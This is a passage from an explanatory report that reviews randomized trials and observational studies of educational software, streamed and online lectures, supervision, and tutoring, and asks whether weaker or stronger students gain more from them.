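The same program can seem to help weak or strong students more, depending on the test questions. In Delhi, Muralidharan and colleagues wrote their own test, with questions ranging from early primary school to grade level. The math gains appeared only on questions below grade level, where the software had done most of its teaching. On the annual school exams, which test grade-level material, lottery winners did no better in math than lottery losers. They scored 0.19 SD higher in Hindi, because more of the Hindi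 work was at grade level.

Only the third of students who started out strongest gained on the school exams. The other two-thirds gained just as much on the researchers' own test, but what they had learned was too basic for the exams to measure. Judged by the school exams alone, the software would have appeared to help only high achievers.

Muralidharan and Singh found that in the Rajasthan government schools, the weakest third of students gained more than the strongest third on easy questions, but the strongest third gained more on hard math questions. Whether a test favored weak or strong students would therefore have depended on how hard its questions were. On the official exams in grades 5 and 8, students gained nothing at any starting level. Over 97% of the math questions that Mindspark gave eighth graders were below grade level.

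In the Dominican trial, the gains after two months were almost entirely on below-grade questions. By six months, students had also improved on grade-level questions, though this result was less certain. ALEKS taught both the ninth-grade curriculum and earlier skills that students had missed, and students reached the grade-level topics later. Students who start further behind need longer to reach those topics, so a short trial with a grade-level test will miss more of what they learn.

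A test can also favor weak students. The test in the model schools followed an international framework for fourth graders, though the students were in grades 6 to 8. Its questions varied widely in difficulty, but it may still have measured catching up on basic skills better than progress beyond them.

In studies that use state exams, a program that teaches weak students material from earlier grades may look less effective for them than it is. This does not explain the result that Eames and colleagues found, because the MAP test spans grade levels.

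### Why the trials and the classroom data disagree

The students and schools seem to explain more of the difference between the trials and the American data than randomization does. The Dominican students gained about 0.02 SD per hour on the software, four times the average in American classrooms. But the gain per hour in the randomized trial in Tennessee was much closer to that average.

The trials also differ in which students count as strong. In most of them, "strong" means strong for a school where nearly everyone is behind. The median Dominican ninth grader began with 9 of the 337 topics in the ALEKS course, and the average eighth grader in the Rajasthan government schools did math at a fourth-grade level. High achievers in American data include students working above grade level. If their advantage comes from moving ahead of their class, as the comparison with Newark suggested, it won't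 show up in a trial where few students are ready to do that. The Russian and Maine trials covered more ordinary schools, and the results were mixed, with a hint of larger math gains for strong students in Russia and larger gains for weak students in Maine.

Another difference is what weak students would have done without the software. In Delhi they were learning almost nothing, so a program that taught them anything was a large improvement. In the Chinese programs that taught both subjects, sessions outside lesson time raised scores by 0.15 SD, while those during the school day raised them by only 0.03 SD. This suggests that students learn something from ordinary lessons even in poor schools. A weak student in an American school may already get small-group help or a remedial class, so the software has to teach more than that help does to show a gain. A strong student may only miss a lesson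 on something they already know.

Setting work at each student's level only partly explains who gains most. It probably helped the weakest students in the model schools, and the review in *Disrupting Education?* found that the largest gains in earlier trials came from programs that did this. But the Chinese software gave everyone in a grade the same work, and weak students gained as much in math as strong ones. MAP Accelerator does adapt to each student, and high achievers still gained more.

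The remaining factor is protected practice time. Students in the Chinese trials had to attend, and a supervisor recorded attendance. In the Dominican Republic and the Rajasthan government schools, the sessions were part of the timetable, and in the Indian trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues, school staff protected the practice time. In American classrooms, many students never log on, and those who start the year on grade level tend to practice more. Students can still choose not to practice during a fixed session, but the session makes low use much less likely among those who would avoid the software on their own.

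But fixed sessions didn't make practice time equal. In the Dominican Republic, the top tenth of students used ALEKS for more than 38 hours, while the median student used it for 14. In the model schools, a quarter of students used Mindspark for less than 250 minutes and another quarter for nearly 500 or more. These figures don't show whether the heavy users were the high achievers. Protected time could explain much of the difference between the trials and ordinary classrooms if they weren't. But if high achievers did practice more, weak students must have gained more from each hour to end up with equal gains.

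## What happens when the computer replaces the teacher?

An hour of software can add to a student's lessons or replace one. If it replaces a lesson, as in Rajasthan's government schools, the student's net gain is what the software teaches minus what the lesson would have taught, which can be negative.

Suppose a teacher's lesson adds 4 points to any student's score. A strong student can work through the software alone and also gains 4 points from it. A weak student gains only 2, because he needs someone to explain the hard step and set the pace. Both benefit if the software is added to the lesson, but if it replaces the lesson, the strong student does no better or worse and the weak student ends up 2 points behind where he would have been. The result reverses if the weak student can't follow the lesson at all, because he then loses little by missing it. This seems to have been the case in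 Delhi, where the weakest third learned almost nothing without the software.

### The same program during and after school

In Ahmedabad, India, the economist Leigh Linden tested a program that students used every day, either during school in place of some teaching or after school as an addition. The sample was 2,156 students in 60 schools run by the nonprofit Gyan Shala, according to *Complement or Substitute?*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programs. Linden, in *Complement or Substitute?*, reports that students who used the software during school scored 0.57 standard deviations lower than they otherwise would have, enough to move a median student down to about the 28th percentile. Using the same program after school raised scores, and weaker students gained the most.

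Linden evaluated a program meant to reinforce what teachers had already covered in class, so the in-school version replaced some of the teaching it was supposed to reinforce. Those lessons were also valuable, since Oreopoulos and colleagues describe these schools as high-performing. In Rajasthan, Mindspark also replaced lessons and still raised scores, but those lessons were mostly too hard for the students. In El Salvador, according to the same review, additional lessons on software did better than traditional lessons led by a teacher. The effect of replacing the teacher therefore depends on how good the lesson was for that student.

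### Live-streamed lectures in Geneva

Before paying for a full streaming system, the University of Geneva asked researchers to test what would happen if students could watch lectures from home. Cacault, Hildebrand and colleagues (2021), in *Distance Learning in Higher Education*, found that streaming lowered the results of low-ability students and raised those of high-ability students.

The experiment ran for two semesters in 2017 and covered eight compulsory courses in subjects such as microeconomics and mathematics. A lottery divided 1,459 students into three groups: 15% never had access to the live stream, 15% always had it, and 70% had it only in some weeks, which the researchers chose at random. Everyone could still attend lectures in person. Students couldn't save the video, and they used their university email login to watch it, so few students would have wanted to share that login.

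Professors then listed which week's lecture each multiple-choice exam question came from. This let the researchers compare the same student's answers on material from weeks with and without the stream, which removes any lasting differences between students.

Cacault and colleagues measured ability by high school grades. On average, access to the stream made no difference to exam results. In their 2019 working paper, Cacault and colleagues report these effects on the chance of answering a question correctly, which averaged about 55%:

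| High school grades | Effect of having access | Estimated effect of actually streaming |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −1.9 points | −18 points |
| Middle three-fifths | 0 | 0 |
| Top fifth | +2.5 points | +25 points |

The effects in the first column are small because students with access streamed only about 10% of the time. The last column scales them up to estimate the effect on students who did watch. These estimates are very imprecise. The loss for the lowest fifth could plausibly be between zero and 37 points, and the gain for the top fifth between 3 and 46.

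Students of all abilities used the stream at similar rates, and nearly twice as often in bad weather as on ordinary days. Cacault and colleagues conclude that most students prefer to attend in person and stream only when getting to class is unusually hard. They think the effects differ because strong and weak students would have done different things on those days. Their model makes this precise. Once a student has chosen how hard to work,

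grade = ability^(2g)

where ability is between 0 and 1, and g is larger for ways of learning that leave more to the student's own ability. It is smallest for attending class, larger for streaming and largest for studying alone. With invented values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for g, a strong student (ability 0.9) and a weak one (ability 0.4) would get these grades:

| | In class | Live stream | Studying alone |
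|---|---|---|---|
| Strong student | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Weak student | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

Both students normally go to class. When the trip is miserable, the strong student stays home with the textbook because doing so lowers her grade by only 0.06, while the weak student still goes because staying home would lower his by 0.29. If the stream is available and the trip is bad enough, both watch it instead. The strong student's grade then rises from 0.90 to 0.94 because the stream replaces studying alone, while the weak student's falls from 0.69 to 0.58 because it replaces the lecture hall.

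Something like this is probably needed to explain the strong students' gains, since it is hard to see why a video of a lecture would teach more than the lecture itself. But nobody recorded which students were in the hall. The researchers had photographs of 42 lectures and paid online workers to estimate the size of the crowd. For every ten students who streamed, about six or seven fewer were in the room, which suggests that some of them would have stayed home anyway, though the margin of error is wide enough that the true figure could be ten, meaning that all of them would otherwise have attended.

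The direction of the results is more believable than their size, which also fits the model awkwardly. The model assumes that strong students lose little by studying alone, yet the estimate implies that watching the stream instead raised their chance of a correct answer by 25 percentage points.

Students in the experiment attended in person most of the time and streamed a lecture now and then, so the headline of the university's 2021 news release, *Online courses reinforce inequalities*, goes further than the experiment did. Michele Pellizzari, one of the researchers, says in the release that definitive conclusions about fully online courses would need more data.

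### Online and in-person courses in American colleges

American researchers have compared whole courses. Two of the main studies were randomized, both in introductory microeconomics.

In *Is it Live or is it Internet?*, Figlio, Rush and Yin (2010) randomly assigned 312 volunteers at a large selective university to attend lectures or to watch recordings of the same lectures online. Both groups had the same professor, website and exams. Among students whose college grades were below the median, the live group scored 4.1 points higher out of 100. Among students above the median, the live group's advantage was 1.2 points and not statistically significant.

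The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that weaker students may have trouble regulating their own study, putting off the recordings and cramming before the exam. The difference between 4.1 and 1.2 could be due to chance, since its standard error is roughly 2.2 points. The researchers also compared students by race and sex, and report that nearly every way they tried of dividing the students produced at least one group that did significantly better with live lectures. More than a third of the live group attended fewer than 20% of the lectures, so the experiment compared recordings with the option of a live lecture more than with the lecture itself.

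In *Does classroom time matter?* (2015), Joyce, Crockett and colleagues randomly assigned 725 students at a public university in New York to one or two classes a week, with the same online materials for everyone. Students with one class scored 3.2 points lower on the midterm and 1.6 points lower on the final, but only the midterm difference was statistically significant. Unlike Figlio and colleagues, Joyce and colleagues found no evidence in their 2014 working paper that students with low grades lost more from having one class.

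One reason may be the course's tight structure. Students took graded online quizzes before and after each week's lectures, and lost marks for missing too many classes. If weak students fall behind online mainly because nobody sets the pace, these rules would have protected them. Students also still had half of their lectures.

The two larger studies weren't randomized, but they cover a much wider range of courses and colleges. *Virtual Classrooms*, by Bettinger, Fox and colleagues, studied over 230,000 students at a for-profit university that taught the same courses online and on its campuses. Students chose the format, so simply comparing grades could mislead. The study instead used the fact that each campus offered a given course in person in some terms and not in others. When a campus offered the course in person, students who lived right beside it were 22 percentage points less likely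 to study online, compared with only about 15 points for those 50 miles away. If grades also change more for nearby students when the in-person class is offered, the format is the likely cause.

Taking a course online lowered the average grade by 0.44 points on a 4-point scale, roughly from a B− to a C, and made students 9 percentage points less likely to be enrolled the next semester. Weaker students lost more. Students with below-median prior grades lost half a point or more, while the effect on the top 30% was not statistically significant. A student with a prior average of about 3.0 lost 0.36 points, and each extra point of prior average reduced the loss by 0.54. By that estimate, a student with a 2.0 average would lose about 0.9 points and a student with a 3.7 would lose nothing.

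The researchers suggest that online students have to manage their own time and that professors can't see how hard they are working, but they couldn't test either idea. Grades may also exaggerate the contrast between stronger and weaker students. A student well above the cutoff for an A can learn somewhat less and still get an A, but the same loss would lower the grade of a student barely earning a C.

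Xu and Jaggars (2013), in *Adaptability to Online Learning*, compared each student's online courses with the same student's in-person courses, using nearly 500,000 enrollments at Washington State's community and technical colleges. A temporary problem, such as a hard term that pushes someone to study online, could still distort the comparison. Online grades were 0.31 points lower for students whose first-term average in in-person courses was below 3.0, and 0.25 points lower for the rest. Students were also more likely to drop an online course than an in-person one, by 5.8 percentage points in the weaker group and 3.9 in the stronger. Weaker students lost more, as expected, but the gap was much smaller than at the for-profit university.

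| Study | Randomized? | What changed | Weaker students | Stronger students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cacault and colleagues | Yes | Option to stream lectures | −1.9 points | +2.5 points |
| Figlio and colleagues | Yes, volunteers only | Recorded lectures instead of live ones | −4.1 points | −1.2 points, not significant |
| Joyce and colleagues | Yes | One class a week instead of two | No evidence of a larger loss | No evidence of a smaller loss |
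| Bettinger, Fox and colleagues | No | Online course instead of in-person | −0.5 grade points or more | No significant effect for the top three-tenths |
| Xu and Jaggars | No | Online course instead of in-person | −0.31 grade points | −0.25 grade points |

These studies are also dated, since all five sets of students enrolled before the pandemic made online teaching routine. The 2024 revision of *Is Online Education Working?* (Altindag, Filiz and Tekin, 2021) includes five post-pandemic semesters at a public university. Students still did better in person, but the difference has become much smaller.

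### From lecture halls to children's classrooms

The college results apply only in part to a ten-year-old who spends math class on practice software, because what the computer does and what it replaces are both different.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Online Education*, an Education Next article by two of the researchers behind the for-profit study, reports that the vast majority of online college courses copy the ordinary classroom instead of using technology to suit the teaching to each student. Adaptive software checks answers and goes back to skills the student missed, which a recorded lecture doesn't do. The harm that weak students suffered from online lectures is therefore a poor guide to what they would learn from adaptive software.

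The college studies are a better guide to what students would lose. Recordings and streams took away the classroom and the people in it, and students who relied on being there did worse. The same could happen in a school that replaces a teacher's explanations with screen time. But schools often use software in place of worksheets or homework, as in the Maine and Russian trials, and students lose much less by switching from one kind of practice to another. Linden's in-school version is closer to the college studies because it took time away from teaching.

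The level of the lesson matters too. The weakest students in Geneva had finished high school and could presumably follow much of a first-year lecture, so missing it would hurt them. A seventh grader doing math at a third-grade level may learn little from a seventh-grade lesson, but could lose a lot if the software replaces a small group where a teacher was working on the skills they lack.

The college results may even be too optimistic for strong students. Cacault and colleagues note that their lectures were too large for much interaction, and that good students would gain much more from attending smaller classes. A strong student in a class of 25 could therefore lose the chance to ask questions and get answers, which a strong student in a hall of 300 never had.

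Children also have less practice than college students at pacing themselves, so losing a teacher should hurt them more. A fixed period with an adult in the room, as in the Chinese trials, can provide some of that pacing. It doesn't replace the teacher's explanations, because the supervisors in those trials could help only with the computers.

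## Can supervision or human tutors close the gap?

A school can protect practice time by making one adult responsible for it. Students then practice much more, and in the largest trial of this approach their test scores rose too. But weak and strong students gained roughly similar amounts, so the gap between them stayed about the same. Programs that give weak students more of an adult's time have a better chance of narrowing the gap, though there is less evidence for them.

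### Staff whose only job is practice

In 2022 Khan Academy began working with 105 government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh, India. It trained the math teachers, set up a helpline and gave awards to schools whose students practiced a lot. Even so, only 44% of the 27,309 registered students used the program at all in 2023–24. Oreopoulos and colleagues think the main reason was that teachers weren't convinced it was worth the time. Internet and power failures and a slow registration process also limited use.

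The following year the researchers used a lottery to give some schools a "lab-in-charge", a part-time worker whose only job was to run Khan Academy. For 31 weeks this person held two sessions a week for each class in grades 6 to 8, kept students off games, reported technical problems and assigned the exercises. At first the exercises followed what the math teacher had just covered. Students then spent about six weeks on skills from earlier grades, and after that they took unit tests and practiced the units they had done badly on. Students who practiced every week could win medals and earphones. The other schools kept the same software but had no lab-in-charge.

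Students in schools with staff averaged 47.4 minutes a week on the platform, compared with 7.2 in the other schools. About two-fifths of the extra math practice took place after school or during holidays, so the sessions seem to have led students to keep practicing outside them.

The abstract gives the number of schools in the lottery, 83, while the main results and Agarwal's summary, *What a Randomized Control Trial in Uttar Pradesh, India, Teaches Us*, use 74. Three schools without staff couldn't give the final test because they had already sent their students home. The researchers then dropped six more schools where students seemed to have cheated on the first test.

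| Schools counted | With staff | Without staff | Students | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the lottery | 28 | 55 | – | – |
| Gave the final test | 28 | 52 | 7,888 | 0.33 SD |
| No suspected cheating on the first test | 24 | 50 | 5,535 | 0.44 SD |

The gain was 0.33 SD across all 80 schools and 0.44 SD across the 74 that remained after the researchers dropped six. Five of the 28 schools with staff gave up during the year because they lacked devices, internet access or support, and four of those five were among the six dropped. The 0.44 SD gain is therefore close to the effect in schools that managed to run the program, so 0.33 SD is a better guide to what a state would get by offering it everywhere.

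In the 74 schools, the strongest third of students gained 0.52 SD, the middle third 0.41 and the weakest third 0.38. These estimates suggest that the gap widened by 0.14 SD, but with a standard error of 0.17, the weakest third could plausibly have gained anywhere from 0.47 SD less than the strongest third to 0.19 SD more. The trial had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.48 SD or more, which is larger than the average gain. The trial also provides little evidence about students who were often absent, since only 42% of registered students took both tests.

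### More than extra minutes

The extra math practice totaled about 19 hours, so students gained roughly 0.023 SD per hour, five times the average that Eames and colleagues found in American classrooms. Students in schools with staff reached proficiency in about three skills an hour, compared with two in the other schools. Each extra skill was associated with a gain of about 0.007 SD, more than twice the American figure. The staff must therefore have done more than add practice time. They chose the exercises and kept students on task, and the prizes and attention may have helped too.

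Matching the exercises to the math lessons probably also mattered. About a quarter of the gain came from questions at students' own grade level, whereas in the Delhi trial of Mindspark the math gains appeared only on easier questions. Agarwal, who works for Khan Academy and is one of the trial's three authors, describes the sessions as a supplement to teaching, but the paper describes them as a substitute for regular instruction. Both descriptions could be accurate if the sessions replaced periods that teachers would have spent on exercises anyway.

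A fixed weekly slot doesn't guarantee any of this. In the Brazilian trial described earlier, a weekly lab session replaced a math lesson and did not raise average scores. The researchers reported evidence of losses in classrooms where students had trouble accessing computers and gains in classrooms without such problems.

### Coaching the teacher

Hiring extra staff for every school is a large commitment. *Teaching Teachers to Use Computer Assisted Learning Effectively* (Oreopoulos, Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) tested giving teachers a coach instead. The coaches, mostly university students, met teachers online for about half an hour a week, helped them set up assignments and pointed out which students were falling behind. The goal was for each student to spend at least an hour a week on Khan Academy.

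The paper's abstract reports gains of 0.12 to 0.22 SD, but this range combines two very different experiments. The 0.22 comes from a one-week review exercise in seven Nashville middle schools. Researchers randomly assigned each student to practice one of two math topics, then tested students on both, with three questions per topic. Students did better on the topic they had practiced. This shows that a week of practice is better than no practice on the same topic, but not that it is better than an ordinary lesson. Only 1,130 of the 3,183 eligible students took both tests.

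The 0.12 SD estimate comes from a year-long trial in Arlington, Texas, with 224 teachers who had volunteered and 10,979 students. A lottery gave half of the teachers a coach. Coaching had no detectable effect on state test scores across grades 3 to 8 as a whole. In grades 3 to 6 the gain was 0.17 SD, or 0.12 after adjusting for differences between the students in the two groups. In grades 7 and 8 the estimated effect was about −0.2 SD, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

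Practice time may explain the contrast. Coached classes in grades 3 to 6 practiced for an average of 35 minutes a week, compared with 8 minutes in grades 7 and 8. Elementary teachers had 70 minutes of math a day and kept the same students all day, while middle school teachers had 50 minutes before their students moved to another teacher. This explanation is sensible, but the overall result is still zero, and a district that bought coaching for all its math teachers should expect a result closer to that unless it also changed the middle school timetable.

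Oreopoulos and colleagues also report that the gains were concentrated in classes that averaged at least 35 minutes of practice a week. Students in these classes scored 0.21 SD higher than students elsewhere with similar previous scores. With a cutoff of 25 minutes, the difference was small and could be due to chance. Other results cast doubt on a firm 35-minute cutoff. When the researchers compared classes in the same school and grade, those that practiced 15 minutes or more a week did better. A later and much larger study by Eames and colleagues found that gains rose steadily from the first hours of practice. In the Oreopoulos study, teachers rather than random assignment determined how much each class practiced, so some of the 0.21 SD may reflect better teaching.

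### Who benefited from the coached classes

Weak students in the high-practice classes gained at least as much as strong ones. In grades 3 to 6, classes with 35 minutes or more of practice were associated with gains of 0.19 SD for students below the median and 0.17 SD for those above it. Comparisons within the same school and grade gave gains of 0.34 and 0.19 SD, respectively, though the 0.34 estimate is imprecise.

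They did this with less practice. Across all the classes in the trial, including those without a coach, students in grades 4 to 6 who started below the median practiced 16 minutes a week, and those who started above it practiced 23. Nearly 3 minutes of the 6-minute gap arose because stronger students were more often in classes that practiced a lot, and the rest arose between students in the same class. The stronger students also moved up a level in about 5 exercises per hour, and the weaker ones in about 3.

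So coaching didn't equalize practice. Even among students whose teachers had a coach, three-quarters of the variation in practice time was between students in the same class.

The researchers interviewed 12 of the teachers whose students practiced most and 5 whose students practiced little. The first group had a fixed time for practice, often the first 20 minutes of the day, and many handed out candy or stickers for progress. They also checked the reports and went to students who were stuck. One teacher sat down with the students who weren't progressing and found that most had been skipping the videos and starting exercises they didn't understand. Asked why her class practiced so much, another said, "Maybe I just have an expectation that it gets done." A teacher in the low-practice group admitted to not really wanting to do it.

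These accounts come from teachers who already knew how their classes had done, so they may overstate how deliberate the success was. But an older randomized trial is consistent with them. Barrow, Markman and Rouse tested I Can Learn, a program used for whole math courses in three urban school districts, where teachers gave extra help to students who weren't progressing. About 65% of students finished the expected number of lessons, compared with about 5% who reach the recommended level on MAP Accelerator. Scores rose by 0.17 SD, and students with lower starting scores gained more.

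### Tutors who visit students during practice

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have tried something between a supervisor for a whole class and a private tutor. Students practice on adaptive software at school while tutors on a video call drop in on several of them in turn. The tutors encourage students and explain things, and the software supplies the lessons. Thomas, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Student Learning with Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring*, tested this in three middle schools with mostly low-income students. (The "AI" in the title is older adaptive software such as IXL and i-Ready.)

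At one school in Pennsylvania, 125 seventh graders used IXL in extra sessions led by teachers of other subjects. In the spring, 52 of them got their math teacher instead, and later also remote tutors, each working with about four students. The other 73 continued as before. By late spring, practice in the unchanged group had fallen to 6 minutes a week, while students with a math teacher and tutors averaged 31.

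The teacher and the tutors helped different students. The table shows how much each raised weekly practice time, in standard deviations, based on the study's estimates.

| | Student 1 SD below the average starting score | Student 1 SD above it |
|---|---|---|
| Math teacher in the room | +0.22 | +0.76 |
| Remote tutors as well | +0.41 more | −0.01 |
| Both together | +0.63 | +0.75 |

A math teacher in the room mostly helped the stronger students, probably because they are more likely to ask for help. The tutors went around to everyone, which helped the weaker students but not the stronger ones. Together, the teacher and tutors raised practice by almost the same amount for weaker and stronger students. School administrators chose the groups, so other differences between the groups could have played a part.

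For three weeks at the end of the year, tutors at a California school worked with 385 seventh graders as they used i-Ready. Practice rose from 24 to 33 minutes a week. Students below grade level passed more lessons than before, but students at or above grade level passed fewer. Thomas and colleagues suspect that the visits interrupted students who were already working well.

In the third school, which had 75 boys and no comparison group, students completed about 18% more lessons per hour once there was one tutor for every four students instead of every eight. Sessions became longer at the same time, so the number of tutors may not be the reason.

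None of this measured learning outside the software. A later year-long study, *Human Tutoring Improves the Impact of AI Tutor Use on Learning Outcomes* (Gurung, Lin and colleagues, 2025), matched students who had human tutors and software with similar students who had only the software, and compared their state test scores. On average, the scores did not differ significantly, but students who had started 1 SD below the mean scored 0.15 SD higher with tutors.

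The study also estimated that the benefit of tutors fell by 0.13 SD for each additional SD in starting score. If that relationship is linear, tutors raised an average student's score by about 0.02 SD and lowered the score of a student 1 SD above the mean by about 0.11 SD. They would then have narrowed the gap by raising weaker students' scores and lowering stronger students' scores. This is another hint that strong students may do better when nobody interrupts them, though it extrapolates beyond the result the researchers emphasize.

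### Visiting weak students and waiting for strong ones to ask

If tutors help weak students and distract strong ones, schools could tutor the two groups differently. Gurung, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, with 635 students in grades 5 to 8 at one middle school. In the fall, all students used IXL without tutors. In the spring, tutors joined by Zoom for two sessions a week, each with about 30 minutes of practice.

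Tutors proactively helped students who had scored below their grade's median on the previous state test. Each tutor had about four of these students and spent seven or eight minutes with each one per session. Students at or above the median got help when they raised a hand or sent a message. Each tutor had about ten of them and spent one to three minutes with each.

The researchers focused on the 287 students closest to the median. With tutors, these students spent 25% more time on IXL and became proficient in 36% more skills. Their growth on the MAP test also increased, from about 1.3 times what is typical nationally for their grades in the fall to about 1.9 times in the spring. The paper reports this as a 61% improvement, meaning 61% of typical growth. Typical growth from winter to spring is only 3 or 4 points, so the improvement is about 2 points, or a little over 0.1 SD.

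The tutors may not have caused all of the improvement. Every student had tutors in the spring, so the only comparison is with the fall and with national norms. Among all students, the improvement in MAP growth was less than half as large as among those near the median, and it was not statistically significant. It also varied oddly by grade. Fifth graders' average score rose 13 points between winter and spring, when 4 is typical, while sixth and seventh graders' averages rose only 3.

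The evidence that the policy narrowed the gap is weaker still. Near the median, growth rose from 1.19 to 2.18 times the typical rate for students whom tutors visited, and from 1.46 to 1.70 for those who had to ask for help. The difference between these improvements is just short of statistically significant. It would also appear if the visited students had happened to do badly on the winter test, because that test ends the fall period and begins the spring one, so a low score makes fall growth look worse and spring growth look better.

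A cleaner comparison is between students just below the median and students just above it, who should be nearly identical except for the kind of help they got. The researchers found no significant difference between these groups. Visits seemed to help more the further a student was below the median, but this pattern wasn't significant either (p = 0.25). On IXL itself, the gap widened. Among all students, those who had to ask for help became proficient in about 8 more skills than in the fall, while those whom tutors visited became proficient in about 5 more.

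The most useful result may be that tutors could wait for strong students to ask for help without seeming to hold them back. This let one tutor cover ten strong students, which frees tutors to spend more time with weaker ones. An earlier experiment by Kenneth Holstein, Bruce McLaren and Vincent Aleven used a live display to show teachers which students were struggling. Teachers then shifted their time toward students who knew less and away from those most likely to ask for help, and the class as a whole learned more.

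### Tutoring at home

Tutoring students at home would avoid the competition for class time. For *Virtual Tutoring with Computer-Assisted Learning*, Oreopoulos, Dong and Low (2026) asked grade 4 to 8 teachers in Toronto, whose classes were already in the coaching program, to name students who were struggling with their Khan Academy work. A lottery then decided which of these students' families were offered free weekly online sessions with a university student, who would be present while the child worked through the exercises. Because only struggling students were eligible, any gain would have narrowed the gap with their classmates.

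In the first year, 45% of the students who got the offer attended at least one session. Families had to fill in a form, create an account on another website, choose a session and log in there each week. In the second year, the teacher's message asked which time would suit the family, and staff set up a standing weekly appointment with a video link. The share who attended at least once rose to 83%. Other things also changed, including the students and the length of the sessions, but the increase is so large that the simpler process probably explains much of it.

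Regular attendance proved harder. Among students who had started, a session took place in only about two-fifths of the weeks. Most hadn't quit, and the typical student came about half the time. About a quarter of the missed weeks included a holiday or a day off school, and nobody rescheduled those sessions.

The offer of tutoring raised Khan Academy practice by about 10 minutes a week, or six hours over the year. In the second year, when the researchers could match practice to sessions, 85% of the increase took place during tutoring sessions, so students did little extra practice on their own.

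On a test at the end of the year, students offered tutoring scored 0.055 SD higher, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.20. At the average return that Eames and colleagues found, six hours of practice would produce about 0.03 SD, and the trial could reliably detect only gains of 0.21 SD or more. The result is therefore consistent with tutoring that worked as well as ordinary practice, but also with tutoring that did nothing. The test favored the program because Oreopoulos and colleagues drew its questions from material that tutored students had practiced. Math grades rose by about 0.08 SD, which was marginally significant, and in the second year students offered tutoring said they enjoyed math more.

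In an Italian program that also used volunteer university students, online tutoring raised math scores by about 0.2 SD. Families had agreed to take part before the lottery, so the trial left out those who would never have signed up. The Toronto result better shows what happens when a school sends an offer to every struggling student's home.

Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest solving the attendance problem in Toronto by moving the tutors into class, where students are already present. This wouldn't guarantee a gain. In the Dominican trial described earlier, classes that got small-group tutoring on top of the software did no better than classes that got the software alone.

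### What it costs

The cost per student depends mostly on how many students each adult looks after. If a school pays someone $25 an hour to supervise two 45-minute sessions a week for 36 weeks, it pays $1,350 for 54 hours of work. That is $54 per student in a class of 25, or about $340 per student in a group of four. Real programs cost more because someone has to recruit, train and schedule the adults.

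| Program | Students per adult | Cost per student per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lab staff with Khan Academy, Uttar Pradesh | A class | About $24 |
| Mindspark in government schools, India | A class | About $39 |
| Remote tutors with software, United States | About 4 | About $700 |
| Intensive human tutoring, United States | 3 or fewer | $3,500–4,300 |

The Indian figures can't be compared directly with the American ones because they reflect Indian wages and Khan Academy charges no license fee. In Uttar Pradesh, 61% of the money went to staff pay and training, so the program would cost several times as much in a country with higher wages, though still far less than tutoring.

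Software can also make tutoring cheaper. In a randomized trial by Bhatt and colleagues, each tutor taught two students while two others practiced on software, and the pairs switched the next day. This cut the cost by about 30%. Scores rose by 0.23 SD, close to the 0.26 SD from an earlier program in which the tutor worked with students every day.

The Toronto program used volunteer tutors, who got a line on their transcript or a reference letter instead of pay. It had trouble finding enough of them during the first year, and some families who had said yes had to wait for a tutor.

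### Whether the support lasts

Supervision seems to work only while it continues. When the Mindspark program in Rajasthan cut back its lab staff in the third year, use of the software fell by about half. Use recovered after several months of intensive monitoring, according to Oreopoulos and colleagues, so the schools hadn't learned to run the sessions without help. In Uttar Pradesh, schools without lab staff had years of access to Khan Academy and used it for 7 minutes a week.

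Coaches are meant to be temporary. The plan in Arlington was for teachers to keep the routine once it was in place, so that later years would cost nothing extra. The trial covered only one year and didn't test this. In Howard County, teachers' use of DreamBox was very stable from one year to the next, which gives some reason for hope, but this was true of teachers who barely used the program as well as those who used it a lot.

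Tutoring programs tend to become less effective as they grow. Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan found an average gain of about 0.3 SD across nearly a hundred randomized trials, but Kraft and colleagues, in a 2026 review that the Toronto researchers cite, estimate only 0.15 to 0.20 SD for large-scale programs. It may be easier to add lab staff than tutors, since lab staff don't teach. But in the Uttar Pradesh trial, students lived at school and the state's own department backed the program, advantages that most school systems lack. Even so, nearly a fifth of the schools with staff dropped out within the year.

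Supervision also doesn't ensure that students use every part of a program. In Tennessee, students practiced in supervised sessions every day but seldom used Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor.

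## Do struggling students use an AI tutor when they have one?

Most struggling students use an AI tutor very little when they have to start the conversation themselves. The best evidence comes from the Tennessee trial, in which students behind grade level practiced math with Khanmigo one click away. Nearly all of them tried it, but the typical student sent it no messages in five out of six exercise sessions that included a mistake.

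### What a conversation adds to hints

Older practice software marks an answer wrong and shows a prewritten hint. Suppose a student adds 1/3 and 1/4 and gets 2/7. The hint might be to find a common denominator, which doesn't help if she doesn't see why she needs one. An AI tutor, which costs almost nothing per exchange, can recognize from the 2/7 that she added the numerators and added the denominators. It can ask whether 2/7 is more or less than the 1/3 she started with, and rephrase the question if she doesn't follow.

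This should help weak students most, because they more often fail to understand a standard explanation. The seventh grader who didn't know what "isolate" meant could have asked. WSB-TV's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet* reports that in a 2023 talk, the founder, Sal Khan, promised every student on the planet a personal AI tutor and suggested that AI could eventually turn average students into outstanding ones. He still argues for AI tutoring on grounds of fairness, writing in *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI* that families with time and money will always find tutoring for their children, so banning AI in schools would hurt the students who have no other tutor.

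A tutor that waits for questions is as easy to ignore as the hint buttons in older software, and students also have to put their confusion into words. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, said that students "aren't great at asking questions well." Those who do ask good questions probably understand most of the material already. Kristen Musall, who teaches geometry at an Indiana high school that adopted Khanmigo early, had seen a few of her most advanced students use AI to learn new topics, while more students used it to find answers. This is one teacher's impression, but a conversational tutor could plausibly widen the gap this way.

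### The trial

Oreopoulos and Low ran the trial in Hamilton County, which includes Chattanooga, in 2024–25 and 2025–26. The daily remedial sessions there last 25 to 40 minutes, with a teacher and about four to eight students in each group. More than a quarter of the students in the trial had a special education designation. In each of the 18 schools, a lottery chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo.

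Students could open Khanmigo from a chat icon on the exercise page, next to suggested prompts such as a request to check an answer. It responded with hints and questions and was not supposed to give answers.

The other grades kept their usual remedial math, which used no learning software in 4 of the 18 schools, only software in 4, and a mix in 10. The programs included IXL and Zearn.

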